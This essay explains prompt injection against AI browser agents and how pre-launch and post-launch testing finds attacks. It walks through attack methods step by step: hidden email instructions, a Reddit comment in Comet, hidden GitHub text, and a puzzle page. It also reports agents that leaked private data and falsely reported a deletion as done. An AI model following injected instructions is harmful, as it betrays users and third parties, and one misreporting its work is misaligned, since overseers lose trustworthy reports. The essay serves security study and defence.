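# Consumer release as security testing for AI agents

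## AI agents, prompt injection and the practice of testing through release

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a browser, an inbox or a payment account, to act on a user's behalf. The model itself only produces text, but some of that text is commands, which ordinary software carries out. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent mode in which the model views pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser, sometimes while the user is logged in to email or a bank. Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension do much the same.

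All of these products shipped with a known weakness to prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. Nobody had a complete defence when companies released the first agents to the public, and there still isn't one. After release, outsiders found many of the specific attacks that worked.

### What an agent has that a chatbot lacks

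Someone who tricks a plain chatbot usually gets only a bad answer, but tricking an agent can gain an attacker much more. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that a stranger could have written, and a way to send information out. An email account provides all three, because anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox contains bank statements and password resets, and the account can send messages. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", still collects new products under that heading, and the 2026 list includes ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July.

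The last of Willison's ingredients is about data theft, but an agent can also do harm without leaking anything, for example by deleting files or spending money. A better list is exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to act. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar scheme from older security work, in which an attacker needs a "source", meaning a way to influence the system, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A browser agent has a great many sources, since every page, advertisement and shared document it opens could carry instructions.

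### One attack, step by step

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example that shows the whole mechanism.

1. An attacker emails the user. The message contains text meant for an AI agent, telling it to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the mail server.
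2. The user, who may never open that email, asks the agent to review the unread messages and summarise the key points.
3. The agent opens the messages. Their text joins the user's request in the model's context, which is the running text from which the model predicts its next step.
4. The next step ought to be a summary. If the injection works, the model instead produces commands to find the tax documents and send them.
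5. The surrounding software carries out those commands with the user's own login. To the mail provider, it looks as though the user sent the documents.

Every component here has worked as designed. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, so an attentive user might still catch the theft at the last step. But that last safeguard depends on the user monitoring a task they delegated so that they wouldn't have to monitor it.

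OpenAI's testers built an automated attacker, a language model trained to find prompt injections, and it planted an email containing one in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

Prompt injection is an attack on the user of a model, unlike jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and talks the model into producing something its vendor forbids, such as a recipe for a weapon. The two are easy to confuse, and Willison complains that developers who confuse them tend to dismiss the whole subject because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem and not theirs.

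### Why there is no patch

Prompt injection has a precedent in computer security. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the American telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. AT&T ended this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

Websites had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a site pasted a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor could type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and prompt injection is named after it. Developers can fix the problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

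A language model has no such second channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or piece of a word). The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all end up in one sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give some labels priority over others. This helps, but a trained model only tends to respect the labels, whereas the database engine always keeps data and instructions separate.

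In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how this tendency fails. They built probes that used a model's internal state to identify which speaker it attributed a passage to. Text that only sounded like a user's command fell in the same region of the model's internal representations as real user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. Before the model generated any tokens, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed.

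There is also a formal argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well an ideal observer could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

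where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At 0 the observer might as well toss a coin; at 0.98 the observer errs one time in a hundred. The error vanishes only if there is no overlap at all. At the model's input there certainly is overlap, because words like "you" and "should" appear in instructions and emails alike and the model converts each into the same string of numbers wherever it came from. Untrusted text also feeds into the computation that selects the agent's actions, and no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding a message. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence operating purely inside such a model can be perfect.

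The theorem proves less than the word "impossible" suggests. Deeper in the network, where the model has context to work with, the proof assumes that the representations overlap, and work like Ye and colleagues' makes this assumption believable. The theorem also doesn't establish whether attacks succeed half the time or once in a million. It shows that even a modest property can't be guaranteed, namely that an agent's decisions stay the same when someone re-encodes a message without altering its meaning. An agent that obeyed every malicious email in every encoding would have this property, so the theorem has little bearing on a tax email in plain English.

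The proof does not apply where separate software, outside the model, decides whether an action may go ahead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends this approach. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules around it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. But the rules are hard to write. A phone app's maker can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed job, whereas an agent's job changes with each request. If a user types "deal with my email", it is hard to say in advance which messages the agent should be allowed to send. Agents are also useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they work, from a manual or a colleague's note. A rule that stopped them from ever doing so would prevent many attacks, but it would also prevent much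 of the work agents are used for.

For these reasons, a repair to an agent, unlike a repair to a database, usually leaves the underlying weakness in place. Willison listed seventeen products and features on which this kind of data theft had worked between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the stolen data left, but the model could still follow a stranger's instructions.

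The best evidence that prompt injection may be becoming easier to prevent comes from Anthropic's Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on it succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios when two extra protections scanned incoming content and blocked dangerous actions. Without them, the rate was 3.7%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who could try fifteen times succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. This is real progress, but 2% is still a high failure rate for a security measure, because an attacker can send the same email to a great many people. More training does not reliably help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A review of the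 field, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), describes the defences so far as "partial risk reduction, not a general solution", and OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

### Testing through release

Testing through release means launching a product widely while a known class of flaw is unresolved, and relying on outsiders to find the particular cases. The definition has three conditions, and a launch has to meet all of them:

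1. The developer knows at launch that a class of flaw exists and that nobody has solved it.
2. Access is wide, in the sense that ordinary people can sign up without anyone selecting them for skill or for tolerance of risk.
3. The developer counts on people outside the company to turn up specific instances of the flaw.

Atlas meets the first two. It was a public product, and within days of the launch OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes the post at length.

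OpenAI might dispute the third. Before the launch, it did extensive red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) mentions thousands of hours on prompt injection alone, and the automated attacker described above found strategies that had appeared in no outside report. But a company can test extensively and still rely on outsiders to find the weaknesses it missed. The first protections Stuckey listed were systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns once OpenAI becomes aware of them, which cannot help a campaign's first victim. OpenAI also pays outsiders for new attacks and promises to "keep learning from real-world use". Developers call the policy of releasing early and learning from use "iterative deployment".

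Anthropic, by contrast, opened Claude for Chrome in August 2025 as a research preview, a developer's label for an early release presented as unfinished, often to a limited group. Willison (2025) credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks, including a test in which 23.6% of attacks succeeded when the agent worked autonomously without added safeguards. Prompt injection was just as unsolved, but a pilot does not meet the condition of wide access.

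Testing an agent's security through release differs from the familiar practice of releasing beta software and fixing the bugs users run into. When a beta version of a word processor crashes, the user, who agreed to try unfinished software, mostly loses time and can notice and report the crash. A hijacked agent may leave no sign that anything went wrong, and nobody can call back a tax return that has reached a stranger. Prompt injections also don't turn up by accident in normal use, as crashes do, because somebody has to write them. Ordinary users therefore make poor testers. They mostly contribute exposure to attacks, along with activity that the developer can monitor for signs of attack.

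Testing an agent with consenting red teamers avoids most of the risks that testing through consumer release poses to users. Red teamers know what to look for and can use dummy accounts that hold nothing worth stealing, so a successful attack results only in a report.

### Who is involved

The developer builds the agent, decides when to launch it and is usually the only party able to change it. The user chooses to switch it on, probably without reading the warnings. The user's inbox also contains information about other people, who made no such choice. In one attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email disguised as routine office business was designed to make ChatGPT find an employee's full name and address and submit them to an outside site. The employee was a third party who need not have used ChatGPT. OpenAI says the attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

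Researchers look for flaws to get them fixed. They usually demonstrate a flaw with a proof of concept, which shows that an attack works without harming real users. Most then follow coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to the developer and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. A team at the browser company Brave did this with Comet in August 2025 and later reported similar flaws in other products. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, an account by one of the team's researchers, adds that OpenAI adopted several of the team's recommendations in Atlas. A published prompt injection may still suggest an approach to every other agent with the same underlying weakness, whereas the details of an ordinary bug published after the patch are of little use against anyone who has updated.

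Some researchers look for flaws to earn bug bounties, which are payments developers make to outsiders for valid reports. The developer decides what counts as valid. OpenAI offers rewards for prompt injections that show a realistic path to exposing users' data. This gives researchers less reason to report an attack that only makes an agent recommend the wrong flat.

Attackers look for vulnerabilities much as researchers do, but do not report what they find. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant extent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

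## What security testing before launch finds and misses

Every kind of security test before launch misses some failures. Even if a product blocks every attack in a test of ordinary size, thousands of attacks could still succeed once enough people use it.

### Staff use, fixed attack sets and private bounties

The cheapest test is to let employees use the product. Their inboxes are as messy as anyone's, so they soon find tasks that the agent misunderstands and cases where it fails to ask for confirmation. They rarely encounter prompt injections, because employees don't usually attack each other.

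A fixed attack set tests an agent against attacks that somebody has already written. One of the best known is AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, which simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task and encounters text containing instructions to do something else. The tester then calculates the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Developers can rerun the whole set on every new version of an agent, which makes it good for catching earlier fixes that have stopped working.

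Testing an agent against known attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle a new one, since developers can train against the attacks they know. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran seven models through AgentDojo. The usual attacks, which pursue a fixed goal of the attacker's, such as emailing a stranger, succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time. Attacks that aimed for an incorrect outcome close to the user's request, such as booking the wrong hotel, succeeded on the first try between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time. With three tries, they succeeded 32.4% of the time against the weakest model. A developer who tested the same agents with only the usual attacks would have greatly overestimated their security.

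In a private bounty, the developer invites selected researchers to test the product before its public release and pays them for what they find. Meta ran one for its agent Muse. The researchers invent their own attacks and may have skills the company lacks, but their number and time are limited, and they concentrate on whatever the rules reward.

### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker whose email fails can write a different one. Testers call an attacker adaptive if it changes its attack in response to the defence, and this often makes a very large difference.

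The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, evaluated how easily a Claude model from October 2024 could be hijacked. CAISI reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo's office setting succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time in that test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which the team had not practised on.

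*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A program attacked each defence by repeatedly proposing an attack, running it, scoring the result and using the score to write the next one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in an online contest collectively succeeded on every scenario. The paper concludes that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust. It can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result is useful only if the testers tried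 hard.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live web pages and replayed them word for word against seven models acting as browser agents. Between 0.5% and 4% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection, up to 64 attempts in all, and the rates rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and as much as 95% against the others. Many of these successes only corrupted the agent's answer. When the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, the rates were much lower but still too high to count as secure, at 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

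An adaptive test can miss weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen cooperating AI agents search for injections, using shared notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts. When weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, they almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, within 150 queries, so a developer who tested only with those models would have reported a nearly perfect defence. When Argon ran the swarm against itself, the attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of 320.

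These numbers don't describe Google's products, because the researchers had switched off the protections outside the model, and the swarm's goals were arbitrary and mostly harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft. But they do show why an attack's failure may reflect the attacker's weakness more than the defence's strength. *RAISED* (2026), for example, tested its own defence with an automated attacker, which in most configurations never scored a point and so had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed search is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

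The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks varies a good deal. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model and found that the best attack's average success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another small model the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that checks the agent's actions from outside the model. A handmade adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2%. This fits the argument that rules enforced by separate software hold up better than a model's training, but one handmade attack is weak evidence. Progent also lowered the agent's score on its legitimate Slack tasks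 from 47.5% to 20.8%.

### Open competitions

A company can also invite the public to attack its models in a simulated setting. The largest such contest took place in March and April 2025 on a platform run by the security firm Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Several of the models were unreleased at the time, so the contest tested them before launch.

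Many of the attempts were jailbreaks typed straight into the chat rather than prompt injections in the sense used here. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded more often, at 27.1% compared with 5.7% for direct chat. The organisers later tested 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and within ten queries most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

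A follow-up on injections hidden in outside data, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

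The 0.5% figure does not measure the chance that a malicious email hijacks an agent running on Opus 4.5. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. But they had only one turn, and the count includes many half-formed first tries. The model looks worse when measured by scenario, because at least one participant succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes also rose roughly linearly with attempts. The line would have flattened if participants had been running out of weaknesses to find, so many attacks presumably remained undiscovered when the contest ended.

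Contests also find attacks that work across many models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests because current models increasingly resist well-known attacks. But once a contest ends, its attacks become a fixed set too. Kurakin and colleagues note that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

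### The ChatGPT Agent tests of July 2025

Outside evaluators examine a single product, often with help from its maker. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its Comet browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack that made the agent open the user's Gmail account and send its contents to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead says the company fixed these flaws before launch, but Brave's researchers still found a prompt injection that worked on Comet.

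CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how a flaw can get past testing before launch. OpenAI released the agent in July 2025. It operates a computer for the user and can use websites where the user is logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system was put together, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

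At first CAISI thought nobody could exploit the software flaws, because OpenAI's other protections blocked such attacks. Then its team combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI's account leaves out the technical details, but tests of the separate parts could easily miss such a chain. Someone reviewing the software would find the flaws, ask whether an outside attacker could reach them, and conclude that they couldn't. Someone testing the model would plant instructions in a web page and check whether the agent did something harmful, quite possibly in a simulation without the flawed software. Both could do their jobs well and pass the product, even though a hijacked agent is already inside the protections and can reach a flaw that the attacker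 can't.

Tests that score one action at a time can also miss attacks made up of routine steps. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that carries out a ransomware attack by listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each of which is a routine administrative action. A model can also pass a test of recognising injections and still follow them. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify web pages as safe or malicious and, separately, to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly classified the page as malicious.

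CAISI had early access before launch, but it red-teamed the released system, so the two flaws it found had already reached the public. Testers can do deeper work before a release. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of internal monitoring models and switched off individual protections so that it could test the rest. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It was testing for jailbreaks, though, and OpenAI describes CAISI's work on the security of its agents as a preliminary step.

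### Attacks on whole systems

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system using whatever combination of weaknesses gets them furthest. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their IBM Research team ran in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed fixes. Anyone able to file a bug report could hide instructions in it that did not appear on the page but were in the raw text the assistant read. When the code's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, it followed the hidden instructions. The developers had restricted the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands had little-known features that could run any other command. The testers used these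 features to take control of the machine running the assistant, and from there they could reach copies of other customers' code.

The other product let users build agents and ran their code with few restrictions, on the assumption that users would add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. When asked for code to connect to an outside machine, the model flagged the request as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran the code anyway. Users could also run code from a debugging page without involving the model, so testing the model would not have found that route. Data from earlier sessions remained on the machine, where a later user might find it.

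Afterwards the testers asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The GitHub team replied that a user who requested a review was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The user couldn't see the hidden instructions, so the consent meant very little. The team had based its list of approved commands on those the agent often used in performance benchmarks. This was a sensible way to find out what the agent needed, but it was badly suited to predicting what an attacker could do with it. The team had also trusted the company's existing monitoring, which was built to detect suspicious traffic from outside, whereas the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service.

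Eykholt and colleagues had the source code of the GitHub assistant, which made their work faster, though they think a determined attacker could have managed without it. Two products are too few to show how common such holes are, but they do show that an ordinary corporate review process can let them through.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) took a less structured approach. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used six agents and tried to break them in any way they liked. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging, files and other tools. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own machine and email account and could talk to people on the chat service Discord. The paper presents eleven case studies and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

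Many of the breaches needed no technical skill. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent she didn't own, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after some discussion, and with her approval, it reset its own email program and said the job was done. The reset left it unable to use the account, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another agent refused a second researcher's direct request for the Social Security number in its owner's email. When he asked for the whole email, it gave him everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. He also got a list of 124 emails from the first agent by telling it that time was running out, and most of them had nothing to do with him.

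A fixed set of attacks would probably have missed all of these failures, because they developed over long conversations with several people and depended on what the agent remembered and which tools were missing. A tester who relied on the agent's own report would also have recorded the deleted email as a success. But the agents had very few restrictions, and in some cases had full administrator rights over their machines, so they were easier to break than a finished product should be. Several attacks also failed, including an attempt to get help with forging email. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail.

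### What a clean result allows

Suppose that a developer runs 300 attacks against an agent and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. Anthropic found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, so the true rate there could be as high as about 2.3%.

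One per cent sounds small, but attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%. Attackers can also target many users. If a million users each face one attack a month, a 1% success rate means 10,000 hijacked agents a month. The table shows how these figures change at lower success rates.

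| True success rate | Attempts without a success needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Hijacks a month among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1% | 100 |

The shakiest assumption behind these estimates is that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. The rule of three accounts for bad luck in drawing attacks from a given pool, but not for an attacker who draws from a different pool. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' failure rate rose from a few per cent to as much as 95% when the attacks changed. A developer who ran 30,000 old attacks without a failure would still not know how often new kinds of attack would succeed.

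Repeated attempts may not be independent either. CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each. A single try succeeded 57% of the time on average, so if tries were independent at that rate, 25 of them would almost certainly have produced a success. The actual success rate after 25 tries was 80%. A 57% average can include some attacks that nearly always work and others that almost never do, and repeating the second kind doesn't help much. The formula therefore overstates what an attacker gains by resending the same attack.

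An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the Google DeepMind study, a 13% success rate after 150 queries would imply about 26% after 320 if the queries were independent, but the swarm reached 34%. Against an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 90%, which matches the swarm's result. These comparisons are rough because they use only 100 scenarios, but they suggest that the formula gives a fair first estimate for a persistent attacker, with errors in both directions.

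The assumption of one attack per user per month is only an illustration, because nobody has published a good figure for how often users' agents encounter attacks. Chen and colleagues identified about 58,000 different pages containing an instruction meant to divert an agent, all read by Perplexity's browser agent between September 2025 and September 2026. They don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so their count doesn't give a rate per user. If only one user in a hundred encountered an attack each month, the estimate would fall from 10,000 hijacks to 100. Some hijacks would also do no damage, for instance because the user refused to confirm the action.

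The average of 10,000 hijacks a month doesn't depend on the attacks being independent, but the total would be steady from month to month only if they were. With a million independent attacks, it would almost always be within a few hundred of 10,000. Real attackers, however, copy what works. If one of them sends the same email to a million people whose agents all run on the same model, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. A product could go many months with hardly any hijacks and then have several hundred thousand in a day.

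## How soon after launch outside researchers find flaws

A security researcher posted a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas the day OpenAI released it, so its time to first public exploit (the number of days from launch to the first published working attack) was zero. For some other agents, it was a few weeks. These figures are a limited guide to a product's security because they also depend on how many people were looking for flaws and when they chose to publish.

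### Launches, reports and fixes

Most of the dates below come from the people who found the flaws. Tracebit, a security company, found one in Gemini CLI, a Google agent that programmers use in a terminal. Chaikin and Sahib described two flaws that the browser company Brave found in Comet, the first in *Agentic Browser Security* and the second in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Futurism reported the launch-day attack on Atlas, and Jordà (2025) published another for the security company NeuralTrust in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*. LayerX, which sells browser security software, tried one attack, a web page with a puzzle on it, against six products. The launch dates of Comet and Atlas come from Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

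| Agent and attack | Launch | Private report | Made public | Fix | Launch to report | Launch to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, hidden command | 25 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 25 July 2025, 28 days after the report | 2 days | 33 days |
| Comet, page summary | 9 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | First patch 27 July 2025, incomplete | 16 days | 42 days |
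| Comet, screenshot | 9 July 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | No date given | 84 days | 104 days |
| Comet, puzzle page | 9 July 2025 | 20 October 2025 | June 2026 | None; Perplexity closed the report | 103 days | About 11 months |
| Atlas, hidden text in a document | 21 October 2025 | None known | 21 October 2025 | No date given | – | 0 days |
| Atlas, address bar | 21 October 2025 | None listed | 24 October 2025 | No date given | – | 3 days |
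| Atlas, puzzle page | 21 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | June 2026 | Fixed, no date given | 9 days | About 8 months |
| Claude for Chrome, puzzle page | August 2025, as a preview | 26 January 2026 | June 2026 | Patch failed | About 5 months | About 10 months |

Researchers privately reported flaws in Gemini CLI 2 days after launch and in Comet after 16 days, but held back publication. The earliest known public reports therefore came after 33 and 42 days, much later than for Atlas. The Gemini CLI flaw may have been posted before day 33, since Tracebit mentions several people who independently found at least part of it before Google fixed it.

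### What failed in Comet

When a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, the browser passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the thread. With no further input from the user, the agent collected the user's email address, found a one-time login code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a public reply. A stranger could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

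Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading a user's data on another. It gave no protection here because the agent moved from Reddit to Gmail as the user could have done, using the user's own logins.

Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report and issued a patch within two days, but a retest the next day showed that the patch was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

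Trail of Bits' audit for Perplexity suggests why a retest can mislead. One of the firm's attacks worked with accidental spelling mistakes in its text, but when the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. If changes that small can decide the outcome, a patched agent's refusal of one text is weak evidence that it will refuse a slightly different one.

Trail of Bits did its audit in April 2025, about three months before Comet went on sale. The auditors' attacks began in the same way as Brave's, with a user asking for a summary of a page that an attacker had prepared, so Perplexity knew about this kind of attack before launch. The public learned of the audit only in February 2026. The first known exploit of Comet therefore came before the launch, although the first public one in the table came six weeks after it.

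Researchers later reached the same model by other routes. Brave's second attack hid instructions in an image as faint text that a person would barely notice, and Comet read them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, the security company Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. A related attack took over the user's password manager. A developer who protects one of these routes may leave the others open.

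### What failed in Atlas

On launch day, a researcher put pale grey text in a Google Docs document, and when someone asked ChatGPT to summarise the document, it replied "Trust No AI" instead. The news site The Register reproduced the result. Nobody lost anything, but the document had overridden the user's request, which is the first step of a more damaging attack.

*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), published two days after the launch, described a second demonstration. When the agent clicked a button on a web page, the button could replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a link to a fake login page. The attack also depended on the user later pasting and opening the link without looking.

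Atlas had a different kind of flaw in its address bar, where the user can type either a web address or an instruction to the agent. Jordà found that an attacker could put instructions in text that resembled a web address but was not a valid one. Atlas didn't recognise the text as an address, so it treated all of it as a request from the user. Jordà argues that the attacker's instructions may therefore have gone through fewer safety checks than text from a web page would.

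The user first had to put the text into the bar, perhaps by pasting it after pressing a "copy link" button on a malicious page. In the demonstration, Atlas only opened NeuralTrust's own website. Jordà also describes an attack that could delete files from Google Drive, but does not demonstrate it.

Much of the Atlas flaw lay in ordinary software, which misinterpreted an ambiguous input. OpenAI could fix that part completely, for instance by having Atlas refuse a malformed address or ask the user what they meant. Comet's flaw with summaries is harder to fix because the model has to read a page to summarise it. Counting exploits gives the two flaws equal weight, although one has a conventional fix.

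NeuralTrust found the address-bar flaw and published it on the same day. Its timeline lists no private report to OpenAI, so OpenAI apparently had no chance to fix the flaw before attackers could read about it. Publishing immediately can make the time between launch and the first public exploit very short.

### One attack on six products

In June 2026, LayerX published a puzzle attack that it had tested on Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and three smaller browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, and once an agent had worked this out, the page asked it to fetch some text from another address. That address led to the user's private code on GitHub, where the agent found login details in a harmless file that LayerX had planted for the test. All six agents handed over the details without objecting.

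According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the flaw, Anthropic issued a patch that didn't work, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three companies never replied. Infosecurity Magazine reported LayerX's account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and asked the vendors for theirs.

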